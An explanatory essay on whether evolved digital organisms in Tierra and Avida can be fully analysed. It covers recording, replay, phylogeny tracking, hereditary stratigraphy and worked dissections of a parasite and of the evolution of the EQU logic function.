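# Can evolved digital organisms be fully dissected and analysed by their programmers?

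## What are digital organisms, and what would it mean to analyse one fully?

A digital organism is a self-replicating computer program that mutates and competes with other programs inside a virtual computer. Biologists and computer scientists use populations of these programs for experiments on evolution, which are slow even with bacteria. In *Avida*, an introduction to the software of that name, Ofria and Wilke write that a population of 10,000 digital organisms can pass through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer. A similar experiment with bacteria took more than ten years.

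Digital organisms appeal to researchers for their speed and their openness to inspection. A digital organism consists entirely of patterns in a computer's memory, and the people who built the first systems claimed they could read all of it without disturbing anything, which no biologist can do with a living cell. Whether that amounts to a full analysis depends on how the organisms work and on what "full analysis" means.

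### How a digital organism works

The genome of a digital organism is a sequence of instructions, much like the machine code of an ordinary computer. An instruction might add one to a number, copy another instruction to a new location, or jump to another place in the sequence. A virtual CPU, a processor that exists only as software, carries out the instructions in order. Some of them copy the genome, so the organism reproduces by running its own code. In a genetic algorithm, the more common use of evolution in computing, the programmer's software instead scores the candidates, selects among them and copies them. Digital organisms copy themselves imperfectly, and memory and processor time are scarce, so variants that copy themselves faster or more reliably become more common.

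The physicist Steen Rasmussen made an early attempt to create digital organisms in 1990. He had noticed that the most successful programs in the computer game Core War replicated themselves. He wrote a similar system whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one. According to Ofria and Wilke, the programs soon began copying code into each other, until no proper self-replicator survived.

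Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, got further at about the same time with a system called Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compares processor time to energy and memory to living space. The memory is a single block, the "soup", which holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has a virtual CPU with four registers (which hold one number each), a small stack for more numbers, and a pointer to the next instruction. The system gives each CPU a short slice of time in turn. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting organisms. It generally deletes older organisms first, but deletes those that generate many errors sooner.

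In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates such changes better. It has 32 instructions of five bits each, so flipping a bit always turns one legal instruction into another. A jump is followed by a short pattern of no-operations instead of a numerical address. No-operations are instructions that do nothing when the CPU executes them, and they come in two kinds, 0 and 1. Execution moves to the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to 1110.

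Tierra introduces errors in several ways. It flips about one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and during copying it flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally executes instructions incorrectly. For example, the instruction that adds 1 to a register occasionally adds 2 or 0 instead.

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of them no-operations that mark addresses, and it does nothing except reproduce. It locates its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy with its own CPU. The first reproduction takes 839 steps. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* includes an annotated listing of the ancestor as an appendix, which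 gives its date of origin as 1 January 1990 and its parent as "human".

An organism in Tierra cannot write into another's memory, but it can read and execute what it finds there. Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run. One can arise when a single bit flips in instruction 42 of the ancestor, turning the mark for the copying routine into the mark for the organism's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter of that length, which lacks the copying routine. The daughter can reproduce only near an intact organism, where its call for a copying routine reaches the neighbour's.

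### What Avida added

Tierra rewards only replication. The physicist Chris Adami, who began working with it in 1992, wanted organisms to evolve solutions to problems he chose, such as adding two numbers. He monitored their inputs and outputs and gave extra processor time to any organism that output the sum of two inputs. The organisms evolved to perform some simple tasks, but Tierra was awkward for this kind of research, so in mid-1993 Adami started work on his own platform, Avida, with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown.

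Each Avida organism occupies its own cell and by default cannot read or execute another organism's code. Its CPU has three registers, two stacks and four movable pointers into memory. To reproduce, the organism allocates memory, copies its genome with an instruction that reads at one pointer and writes at another, and splits off the copy. The experimenter sets the probability that the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of copying. The offspring usually lands in an occupied cell, killing the occupant. The standard language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them is a legal program, though not necessarily a useful one.

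Avida organisms can also read numbers, compute with them and output the results. The default environment rewards nine logic operations. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, explain that the organisms have only one logic instruction, NAND, which yields 0 only where both inputs are 1, and that they can build every other logic operation by combining NANDs. An organism that performs a rewarded operation gains "merit", which sets the speed of its CPU. An organism with twice the merit of a rival executes twice as many instructions in the same time, so it has more CPU time for copying itself.

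This difference matters a great deal for analysis. In Tierra, code is useful if it helps an organism leave copies, and nobody specified in advance how it should help. Even using a neighbour's copying routine counts. Avida's experimenter has a list of named tasks, and the software records whether an organism performs each one, so a researcher can expect a definite answer about which instructions an organism needs for a particular task. However, the experimenter's choice of tasks then determines part of what selection favours. Ray had objected to simulations with predefined measures of fitness, arguing that organisms would find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of. Avida is a compromise, because its organisms still have to copy themselves and the tasks only earn them time to do it.

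Digital organisms are one kind of evolved software, a term for any program, circuit or network produced by repeated variation and selection instead of a person's design. Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas by scoring them on a task, then recombining and mutating the best ones. An evolved neural controller is an artificial neural network that controls a robot or a simulated animal. Selection sets its connection strengths and sometimes its wiring. An evolved circuit is an arrangement of electronic components, often on a reconfigurable chip, produced by many rounds of testing how candidate circuits behave.

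### Four meanings of "fully analysed"

Someone who claims to have fully analysed a program may mean any of four things. Access means they can read every part and every state of the program without disturbing it. Attribution means they know which parts cause which behaviour. Explanation means they can say why the program behaves as it does in an account shorter than the program itself. Prediction means they know what the program will do under conditions nobody has tried.

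Instructions 4 to 7 in Ray's listing of the ancestor show how these differ. All four act on one register, cx.

| Instruction | What it does | Value of cx afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| zero | sets cx to 0 | 0 |
| or1 | flips the lowest bit of cx | 1 |
| shl | shifts the bits of cx left, doubling it | 2 |
| shl | doubles it again | 4 |

Access provides this table, which contains the text of the program and the state of the register after every step. It is a complete record of one run, but it does not show which lines the result depends on. To find that out, one has to work out what would have happened if the program had been different, for instance by replacing a line with a no-operation and running the program again (a knockout). Removing the second line gives 0, and removing either doubling gives 2. The effect of removing the first line depends on the register's starting value. If the register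 happened to hold 0, removing the line makes no difference, so the line appears unnecessary; if it held 6, the program ends at 28. A reader can work this out by hand for four lines, but that is still the same experiment, and it becomes impractical for a long program with many loops and jumps.

Knowing the role of each line does not explain why the organism needs a 4. A few instructions later, the ancestor searches backwards for the mark at its own beginning. The mark is four no-operations long and the search returns the address just past it, so the organism has to subtract 4 to get the address of its first instruction. The fragment builds the 4 from a single bit because the language has no way of writing a number directly into a program. "These lines compute the length of the start mark" is a good explanation, but the table alone would not provide it. The explanation is easy to find here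 because Ray wrote the lines for that purpose and said so in a comment, whereas evolved code has no comments.

The explanation does not guarantee a prediction either. Tierra's shift instruction occasionally shifts by two places or by none, so the fragment leaves 8 or 2 in the register, and predicting when this will happen requires knowing the random numbers used in that run. If a mutation spoils the start mark, the four lines still yield 4, as the explanation says, but the backward search continues past the organism's own beginning and, if a neighbour is within range, stops at the neighbour's mark. The organism then computes a length that includes the neighbour. Predicting this requires knowing what lies next to the organism in the soup, and the genome does not contain that information.

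It is also possible to predict a result without being able to explain it. Anyone who sees that the first line clears the register can predict that the register will normally hold 4 at the end of the fragment, whatever it held before, without knowing what the 4 is for.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, draws related distinctions for the programs that scientists rely on, such as climate models and neural networks. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data it used. She holds that a person can have any of these without the others.

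Paul Humphreys, another philosopher of science, had suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine every step. Creel replies that checking a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime. More importantly here, she argues that even a person who finished might have access without attribution, because they might not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. She also gives genetic programming as a case where functional transparency may fail. People may know what class of algorithm they have but not the algorithm itself, because no human wrote it and evolved algorithms are often long and unintuitive.

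Creel illustrates run transparency with a telescope carried by a balloon, in which cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data. Nobody could find that fault by studying the code. Tierra has a close parallel. Ray compared its background mutations to cosmic rays, and they can change an organism's genome in the middle of its life, so the program that ran can differ slightly from the genome the organism had at birth.

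Creel's scheme partly overlaps with the four senses. Structural transparency requires access to the code, but also an understanding of how the code produces its result. Attribution is close to structural transparency, and explanation is close to functional transparency. Creel does not list prediction separately, but treats it as something that a good model of a program's structure makes possible. She allows that for some programs nobody can know the output without completing the computation. One reason to list prediction separately for digital organisms is that they keep mutating and their neighbours also change.

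## What can a programmer record, and is the record ever complete?

The people who built and used the first digital organisms made strong claims about how much of them a researcher can observe. Ray writes in the abstract of *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that it is possible to "extract information on any aspect of the system without disturbing it", from the family tree of the whole community to the genome and "metabolic processes" of one organism. He also told O'Neill (2003), for the *PLoS Biology* article *Digital Evolution*, "You can instrument it 100%". O'Neill also quotes Richard Lenski, a microbial ecologist at Michigan State University who works with both bacteria and Avida. Lenski said that speed mattered less to him than the ability to "dissect the outcomes of evolution with absolute precision", and gave the example that "there are no missing links in the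 digital world".

These claims are mostly about access and ancestry. Instrumenting a system means measuring what happens in it, and a missing link is a gap in a line of ancestors. By "dissect", Lenski also implies some attribution. But neither man claims that anyone can briefly explain why each evolved organism works, or predict how it will fare among new neighbours.

Ray could read the whole genome of one of his own organisms but did not explain how it worked. Some 79-instruction organisms in Tierra resist the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite, descended from the shorter one in a single step, can live among them. Ray had the full genomes of both the resistant organism and the new parasite. When he put the two in a soup together, they coexisted in a stable cycle, but he writes only that the parasite has evidently evolved "some way" around the immunity.

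### Reading, storing, replaying and editing

Tierra and Avida are ordinary programs, so a researcher can have them write any register, stack or genome to a file between instructions without changing how the organism runs. Tierra's software counted the instructions each new kind of organism executed in its first and second reproductions, the errors it made and the instructions it copied. *avidaR* (Ortega and Fortuna, 2023) describes a much larger collection, a searchable database of just over a million Avida organisms. It holds each organism's genome, along with the logic operations it performs and the sequence of instructions it executes while reproducing in each of 1,000 environments. About half of the organisms are variants of 200 originals. Each original has 100 instructions, each of which can be replaced by 25 others, and the database holds all 2,500 of the resulting single-instruction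 variants.

Researchers can record much less about Lenski's bacteria. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor in 1988, and by 2003 they had passed through more than 30,000 generations. Sequencing a bacterium means breaking it open, so researchers sequence a cell's relatives and assume that the cell had the same DNA. Lenski told O'Neill that his group found key mutations in one regulatory gene indirectly, by measuring the activity of the bacteria's genes and working backwards from the changes.

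Tierra records ancestry with a "gene bank", a routine that detects new genotypes and saves them to disk. A genotype is a particular sequence of instructions, which many organisms may share. The bank labels each genotype with its length and a three-letter code, so the ancestor is 0080aaa and the first mutant of the same length is 0080aab. It also stores the date of origin and the name of the parent genotype, so a researcher can rebuild the family tree. Over several days of running Tierra, Ray accumulated over 29,000 self-replicating genotypes in more than 300 sizes. Teams led by Lenski and Adami later used Avida to follow an unbroken genealogy from a simple self-replicator to an organism that performed many logic functions.

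The nearest equivalent for the bacteria is a set of frozen samples. Lenski's laboratory froze a sample of each population every 500 generations, and researchers can revive the cells and compete them against their own descendants. This is a better record than any palaeontologist has, but each sample contains only some of the cells alive on one day, and the generations between samples are gone. Sequencing many samples shows roughly when a mutation appeared and how common it became, but not which cell descended from which.

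Researchers can also replay digital evolution. The "random" numbers in a simulation come from a formula, which always yields the same series from the same starting number, called the seed. Running the same program with the same settings and seed therefore repeats every mutation and every death. When Ray repeated a run with only the seed changed, the organisms shrank to a minimum of 22 instructions in one run, 27 in another and 30 in a third.

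He also started new soups from organisms he had saved. With mutation switched off, he assembled a community of hosts of twenty different sizes and ran it for 30 million instructions, after which only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite. Resuming an old run at an exact moment requires a fuller record than saved genotypes: a copy of the whole soup, the state of every CPU, the order in which organisms are due to run and to die, and the position in the series of random numbers.

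A microbiologist can also revive a frozen population and let it evolve again under the same conditions. But the new mutations will be different, so this repeats only the starting point of the original history.

The difference is greatest in editing. Geneticists can delete or replace genes in *E. coli*, but Lenski described to O'Neill an Avida experiment that he called "impossible" in any other system. The software tests how each mutation would affect the organism's fitness, then allows or blocks it before it takes effect in the population. The experiment shows how much long-term adaptation depends on mutations that are harmful or neutral when they first occur. Adami could replace the instruction set or the structure of the processor during a run, which he compared to testing a different physics or chemistry. Ray's edits were simpler. He cut the ancestor into two organisms of 46 and 64 instructions,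 each with part of the code for reproduction. Neither could reproduce alone, but both did when he put them together.

### The objection that the world is too simple

Researchers can do all this because they built the world the organisms live in, and some biologists doubted that such a world could teach them much. Francisco Ayala, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, told O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in". Ayala argued that someone who studies a natural system puts nothing in and only marks off a small region of reality. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary ecologist who studies the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, was more sympathetic and said he would welcome the speed and flexibility of digital evolution. But even his bacteria, which start from a single genotype in a clean tube, change what selection favours by interacting with each other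 and with their changing surroundings. He doubted anyone could program these interactions and said Avida captured none of them.

Adami conceded that the digital worlds were "extraordinarily simple". They have no counterpart to transcription and translation, the steps by which a cell makes proteins from its genes, and go "right from sequence to function". But he said that many predictions of evolutionary theory do not depend on such details. He answered Rainey by saying that Avida was changing. For almost a decade every organism had lived in the same environment, but new versions offered different resources. His group was using them to find out what it takes for a uniform population to split into several stable types.

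Lenski said that Avida is an instance of evolution, because its programs really mutate and adapt, and also a model for testing general principles. He did not expect it to explain the history of life on Earth. He had come to the field by repeating his own study of bacteria with digital organisms. The bacterial study had contradicted an influential theory that random mutations tend to do more harm in combination than separately, and the digital organisms gave the same result. He said that if the results had differed, he would have looked for the reason.

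One such agreement is evidence that the result is general, but it does not answer Rainey's complaint, which was about ecology. Ayala's objection seems too strong, because Ray put in a language and a rule for sharing processor time but did not put in parasites. Both critics were asking how much we can learn about nature from digital organisms. Someone can doubt that we can learn much and still accept that a digital organism's record is complete. A complete record is conceivable largely because digital organisms have the simplicity the critics objected to, with no proteins or chemical reactions to miss.

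### Gaps in the early records

Even Tierra's record had gaps. In the version of the gene bank that Ray describes, a genotype was saved only once it had reproduced twice and at least one of the offspring was identical to it, so mutants that died young were not recorded. This kept the bank to a manageable size, and most of the omitted mutants were probably dead ends. But Ray reports that long runs alternated between stable periods and bursts of rapid change, and that at the most chaotic times no organism produced offspring of even its own length. None of those organisms would have qualified, so the record would have been least complete during the most rapid evolution. A parent that never qualified would have had no name, which casts doubt on Ray's claim that the parents' names allow a reconstruction of the entire family tree.

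A list of parents can also omit the source of some of a genome's code. Parasites in Tierra copy inaccurately and move pieces of code from one organism to another, so a genome may contain instructions that its parent never had and that no mutation produced. Ray had not worked out how this happens, but he suspected that parasites cannot distinguish living code from dead code or from code still under construction. In the 51-instruction parasite mentioned above, for example, seven instructions "of unknown origin" replaced one of its parent's. The bank recorded the parasite's parent but not where the seven instructions came from.

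In other cases the information was available but nobody looked at it. Ray let one run continue for fifteen billion instructions and writes that it "was not examined in detail". He did examine one organism alive at the end, which had evolved a trick programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor checks whether it has finished after every instruction it copies, then jumps back to the start of the loop. The evolved organism copies three instructions before each check and jump, so it needs six steps per copied instruction instead of ten. Ray wondered how random changes could have produced this, because the code works only if every component is in place. The obvious place to look for an answer is the organism's ancestors, but he reports nothing about them.

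Lenski had the same problem with Avida, and admitted to O'Neill that too much data was a strange complaint for an evolutionary biologist. The amount of data forced him to decide in advance which hypothesis to test and what to measure. This is good scientific practice, but it also means he looked at only part of the data.

Experimenters can fill many of these gaps by replaying the run. If they keep the program, the settings and the seed, they can repeat the whole run and record whatever they missed the first time. Ortega and Fortuna's database supports something close to this, since it links organisms to a package with the configuration files of the experiment they came from.

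### The cost of an exact family tree

Replay and exact records are easiest to maintain on a single processor. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications*, describe the simplest way to keep a family tree, which is to add an entry for each newborn organism and link it to its parent's entry. They explain that each birth takes the same small amount of time to record, but the number of entries grows in proportion to both the population size and the number of generations. Common systems perform about 200 million replications a day. At 16 bytes per entry, enough for two identification numbers but not for a genome, one day's entries take up 3.2 gigabytes.

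The usual remedy is pruning. The program counts the branches that still depend on each entry. When an organism is dead and its count has fallen to zero, the program deletes its entry and lowers the parent's count by one, which may lead it to delete the parent's entry too. The remaining entries give the exact ancestry of every living organism. That is enough for many research purposes, but it is not a full history, because the lineages that died out have been deleted.

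Pruning becomes difficult when thousands of processors share the work, because an organism's descendants may have migrated to other processors. To find out whether a lineage has died out, the program has to either report every birth and death to a central store or send notices of extinction back along the route the lineage took. Both slow the simulation down. Exact records are also fragile, because messages do go missing on big machines, and losing even one may leave the program unable to determine how two large parts of the tree are related.

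The extreme case so far is the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single very large chip made for AI work. According to *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026), its third generation has 883,350 processors, each with only 48 kilobytes of memory. A processor can communicate directly only with its neighbours, and data can leave the chip only at the edge. The largest simulations on it involve more than a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) replications. At 16 bytes per replication, the family tree would take up 16 petabytes, but the whole chip has only 44 gigabytes of memory.

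### Estimating ancestry from inherited marks

In 2022 Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and Charles Ofria proposed hereditary stratigraphy, a method of tracing ancestry without a central record. It is named after the way geologists read history from layers of rock. Each organism carries a list of random marks that have no effect on what it does. A newborn inherits its parent's list and adds one new mark. Two organisms therefore have identical marks for the generations in which they shared ancestors, and the first difference between their lists shows that their lineages had separated by then.

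If each mark is a single bit, a lineage might accumulate 0110 before it splits in two. If one branch then adds 100 and the other adds 110, their lists are 0110100 and 0110110. The fifth marks match by chance, so the two organisms look slightly more closely related than they are. With one-bit marks, the first marks added after a split match half the time, and the estimate of the split is on average one mark too late. With one-byte marks, they match only once in 256 cases, but the list takes up eight times as much memory. Researchers can correct for the bias because they know its size.

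If every mark were kept, an organism in the five-millionth generation would carry five million of them, so the method discards most along the way. The date of a split is then known only to within the gap between two surviving marks. In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024), a coarse resolution of 33 per cent required 68 marks per genome, 10 per cent required 170, 3 per cent required 435, and 1 per cent required 1,239. The simulations on the Cerebras chip use 64 marks of one bit each, or eight bytes per organism. A processor that holds 256 organisms therefore uses about 2 of its 48 kilobytes of memory for marks.

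To build a family tree, a program sorts the lists by their beginnings, much as a dictionary groups words by their first letters. Organisms share a branch for as long as their marks agree. The program has to treat each discarded mark as a blank that could match anything, and several blanks in a row can enormously increase the number of possible paths. Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis*, sped this up by adding the organisms in order of generation, from lowest to highest. A mark that is missing from one organism will then be missing from all later ones too, so the program can build a bypass around that position once and never search there again. For 10,000 organisms, this cut the time from 15 minutes to about 3 seconds.

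They then rebuilt two trees of a billion organisms each, sampled from simulations with 954 trillion replications. Rebuilding them took 2.6 and 2.9 hours and needed over 600 gigabytes of memory, whereas each simulation had taken 24 minutes.

To measure accuracy, they ran small simulations in which they could also keep an exact tree. They picked groups of three organisms and checked whether both trees showed the same two as most closely related. Random guessing would be wrong about two times in three.

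| One-bit marks per organism | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| 16 | 19.1% | 15.6% |
| 32 | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

An error of 2 per cent is impressive for eight bytes, but it comes from populations of 100 organisms that evolved for 500 generations. In those runs, 64 evenly spread marks are about eight generations apart. Over five million generations, they would be about 78,000 generations apart on average. The large simulations also kept more recent marks than old ones, so they dated old splits even less precisely. Nobody can check the billion-organism trees in the same way, because no exact tree exists to compare them with.

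The organisms in these simulations were also far simpler than those of Tierra or Avida. Apart from the marks, each genome was a single number representing fitness, and the simulator selected and copied the organisms. Researchers can track ancestry at this scale, as the experiments show, but they have yet to do so for a wafer full of self-replicating programs.

### Sampling instead of recording

Moreno and colleagues (2026) use the term "inferential observability" for taking samples and reconstructing the rest, as field biologists do. They contrast it with the "complete" observability that most computational research assumes, in which every state of the model is available. In their largest reported run, 226 million agents evolved for five million generations in about ten minutes. The chip sent out nearly 8 billion genomes, more than the later analysis could handle, so the researchers kept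 1.1 billion, about one for every million individuals that had lived.

Some of the samples contained errors. After 26 February 2026 the chip developed a fault in part of one row of processors, and about 5 per cent of the data words copied out from there contained flipped bits. This corrupted 0.03 per cent of the extracted genomes. Checks on the chip confirmed that the simulation was unaffected, so only the copies were wrong. Such errors might have badly damaged an exact tree, but here the researchers could leave out the affected region, and they went on using the chip for two months.

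The estimated trees were also good enough to reveal a mistake. Without selection, lineages should move across the chip at random, but many moved from the bottom to the top. The researchers traced this to a slight imbalance in migration between processors and corrected it. For questions about whole populations, a sparse sample can be very informative, and Moreno and colleagues are probably right that beyond a certain point extra precision has almost no practical value.

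These records are not enough to reconstruct the history of a particular organism. The marks show roughly when two lineages separated, but not the genomes of the ancestors in between. When only one individual in a million is saved, almost every ancestor on a given line of descent is missing. Lenski's claim that there are no missing links holds for an Avida run with a full genealogy, but not for a sample this sparse.

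It may also be impossible to replay a run. Moreno and colleagues also tested a system for studying the evolution of multicellular life, in which the cells run evolved programs. When the system was scaled from one process to 64, it kept only 47 per cent of its efficiency if the processes had to wait for each other, but 92 per cent if they could carry on without waiting and drop messages when necessary. Without waiting, however, the outcome depends on which messages arrive and when, so the same seed no longer guarantees the same run. The researchers acknowledge that evolution is so sensitive to single events that an inexact replay is unlikely to reproduce an individual outcome.

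One proposal is to allow errors only in the observation where possible, and to keep the simulation itself deterministic. Errors would then affect the analysis but not spread through later generations, and the run could still be replayed. On the Cerebras chip, however, migration between processors is asynchronous, so the history of a run can vary with the timing of the hardware. Tracing an evolved program back through its ancestors, one mutation at a time, still requires a run small enough to record exactly or deterministic enough to repeat.

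## How is a digital organism taken apart, step by step?

The most complete dissections come from runs of that size. The simplest is Ray's account of the parasite in Tierra. Ray numbers the ancestor's 80 instructions from 0 to 79, so a reader can check his account line by line.

### The parasite in Tierra

Before the ancestor reproduces, it measures its length. It finds its start mark, the pattern 1111, and works out the address of its first instruction. It then searches forwards for the pattern 1110, which marks its end, and the search returns the address just past the mark. The organism adds 1, because a dummy instruction follows the mark, and subtracts the address of its first instruction.

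The copying routine has its own mark, 1100, at instructions 40 to 43. If the lowest bit of instruction 42 flips, the mark's third symbol changes from 0 to 1 and the mark becomes 1110, the same as the end mark. An organism born with this mutation has two end marks, and the forward search stops at the nearer one. The table counts addresses from the organism's first instruction.

| | Ancestor | Mutant |
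|---|---|---|
| Position of the first 1110 ahead | 75 to 78 | 40 to 43 |
| Address the search returns | 79 | 44 |
| Address after adding 1 | 80 | 45 |
| Address of the beginning | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 80 | 45 |

The mutant requests memory for 45 instructions and fills it with instructions 0 to 44. Its daughter, which Ray named 0045aaa, therefore inherits the measuring code and the call to the copying routine, but only the first working instruction of that routine.

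The mutant parent still has the whole routine but cannot reach it, because its call searches for 1100 and the mutation has destroyed the only 1100 in its genome. Ray does not mention this, but his listing implies that the parent also has to run a neighbour's routine to produce the first parasite.

A neighbouring host's routine can copy the parasite because the routine contains no addresses. It copies from the address in one register to the address in another, and a third register holds the number of instructions still to copy. The CPU that runs the routine belongs to the parasite, so these registers hold the parasite's address, its daughter's address and 45. When the routine finishes, execution returns to the parasite's own code, which splits off the daughter. The parasite harms the host only by adding competition.

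Ray tested this by growing the parasite alone, where it could not reproduce, and with the ancestor, where it could. The mechanism also explains why the host and parasite populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey. A call reaches only a limited distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions. When hosts become scarce, most parasites' calls fail, and the resulting errors cause the reaper to kill them sooner. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites.

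Ray used the same method to take apart 0080gai, a "hyper-parasite" that exploits the parasites. It differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and Ray traced its effect to two changes. First, its copying routine jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, so a parasite's CPU that enters the routine never gets back to the parasite's code. Second, the hyper-parasite measures itself again after every reproduction. When the parasite's CPU runs the measuring code, it loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into its registers, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite.

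### The unrolled loop

The organism with the unrolled loop, from the end of Ray's fifteen-billion-instruction run, was harder to read. It copies three instructions on each pass. A copying loop needs a counter, which normally starts at the genome's length and drops by one for each instruction copied. This organism's counter drops by two.

The organism's genome has 36 instructions, but the organism doubles this number before requesting memory, so it receives space for 72. In that run, Tierra gave each organism processor time in proportion to the memory it occupied, so the doubling also earns it twice the processor time. The doubled number also serves as the loop's counter, so the loop has to lower it by two for each instruction copied to stop in the right place. Twelve passes copy 36 instructions and lower the counter by 72.

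Each pass of the loop lowers the counter by six, but the loop contains only five instructions that subtract 1. The sixth subtraction comes from an instruction that flips the counter's lowest bit, which subtracts 1 from an odd number but adds 1 to an even one. The counter is always odd at that point, because the doubling makes it even at the start and each pass has already subtracted five. The loop also has a jump in the middle that does nothing useful. Ray labels this jump "junk" and remarks that no human would write code in this style unless "very intoxicated".

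The listing also implies, though Ray does not say so, that the length of the genome must be a multiple of three, because the loop stops only if the counter is exactly zero when it checks. With one extra instruction, the counter would start at 74, fall to 2 after twelve passes and then skip past zero. Someone who understands the loop can therefore predict that adding one instruction, even an otherwise harmless one, should stop the organism from copying itself properly.

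### Two cases Ray left unexplained

Ray could read the 51-instruction parasite, 0051aao, just as easily, but he did not work out how it survives among resistant hosts. He had shown the resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two individuals of the host 0079aab, where it reproduced a little and then disappeared. The newer parasite differs from the 45-instruction one only in that it has seven instructions in place of instruction 39, a dummy that separates two marks. Ray also tested the fourteen 51-instruction genotypes named before 0051aao, and none could invade.

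The cause must therefore be the seven new instructions or the loss of the dummy. Ray does not report what the seven instructions do or what makes 0079aab resistant. Replacing the seven one at a time would have been an obvious next experiment.

The other unexplained case is how parasites move code between genomes. The effect was large enough that populations with parasites kept evolving after Ray switched off mutation, so in his ecological experiments he had to add a rule that offspring must be identical to their parents. He only guessed at the mechanism and gave no worked example. A step-by-step trace of one such event would probably have identified it.

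### Knocking out every instruction

Ray explained his organisms mainly by reading their code. This works well when an organism differs from a known program by one bit, or has only 36 instructions, but it depends on the reader noticing what matters. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a more systematic method on organisms in Avida.

The researchers studied EQU ("equals"), the hardest of the nine logic operations that Avida rewards. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It requires at least five NAND operations. Two invert the inputs, one combines the original inputs, one combines the inverted inputs, and the last combines those two results. The organism also has to fetch the inputs, put each value in the right register and output the answer. The shortest program the researchers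 could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions, and it could not reproduce.

The experiment began with 50 populations, each containing 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor. The ancestor had 15 instructions for replication and 35 no-operation instructions, and it could not perform any logic operation. Performing the simplest logic operations doubled an organism's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. By the end, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

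The researchers chose one of these populations for close study. The first organism in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They made 60 variants of this organism, each with a different instruction knocked out, and recorded which operations each variant could still perform. Knocking out any one of 35 instructions eliminated EQU. Twenty-two of those instructions were also necessary for simpler logic operations, and three for replication. EQU therefore shared much of its code with the organism's other functions and could not be removed as a separate module.

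They repeated the procedure on the first organism to perform EQU in each of the 23 populations. The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The 17 was suspicious because it was lower than 19. That genome turned out to be partly redundant, so single knockouts give only a minimum for the number of instructions needed.

The result is a grid of instructions against operations. It shows clearly which instructions EQU depends on, but not how those instructions compute EQU. To find that out, someone would still have to follow the values through the registers, as Ray did with his much smaller programs.

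### Following the line of descent

The researchers also had the complete line of descent leading to the most common organism at the end of the run they studied. They counted each generation in which an offspring's genome differed from its parent's as a step. The line had 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness only slightly, but two cut it by more than half. One of these came at step 110 and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two individuals ever had this genotype, and EQU appeared in a direct offspring at the next step. The harmful mutation might have survived only because it happened to be in the genome where EQU arose, or EQU might have depended on it. To find out, the researchers reversed only that mutation in the first organism that performed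 EQU, and the organism could no longer perform it. Biologists call this epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. Without the genealogy, these mutations would have been very hard to find. Knocking out an instruction in the finished organism shows whether it is necessary now, but not whether it was harmful when it arose.

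The genealogy also shows that the parts accumulated gradually. Of the 35 necessary instructions, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of those appeared before any organism in the line performed EQU. Many had presumably spread because they helped with simpler operations, but a single history cannot show whether EQU needed those operations. The researchers tested this by changing the rewards, and found that EQU needed some simpler operations to build on, but no particular one. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average. When they removed the reward for one or two simpler operations at a time, 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent) still evolved EQU, compared with 46 per cent under full rewards.

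Researchers can also test a stepping stone, or intermediate step, by removing it from the population. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) describes Avida experiments on phenotypic plasticity, the ability to behave differently in different environments. Researchers killed the organisms that evolved certain intermediate steps and found that those steps were important to the evolution of plasticity.

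### The organism that counted its steps

When a behaviour depends on a long sequence of events, a list of necessary instructions is not much help in explaining it. In *Clever creatures* (2011), Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues presented case studies of evolved digital organisms, including one that counts its own steps. They described that organism much more fully in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (2013).

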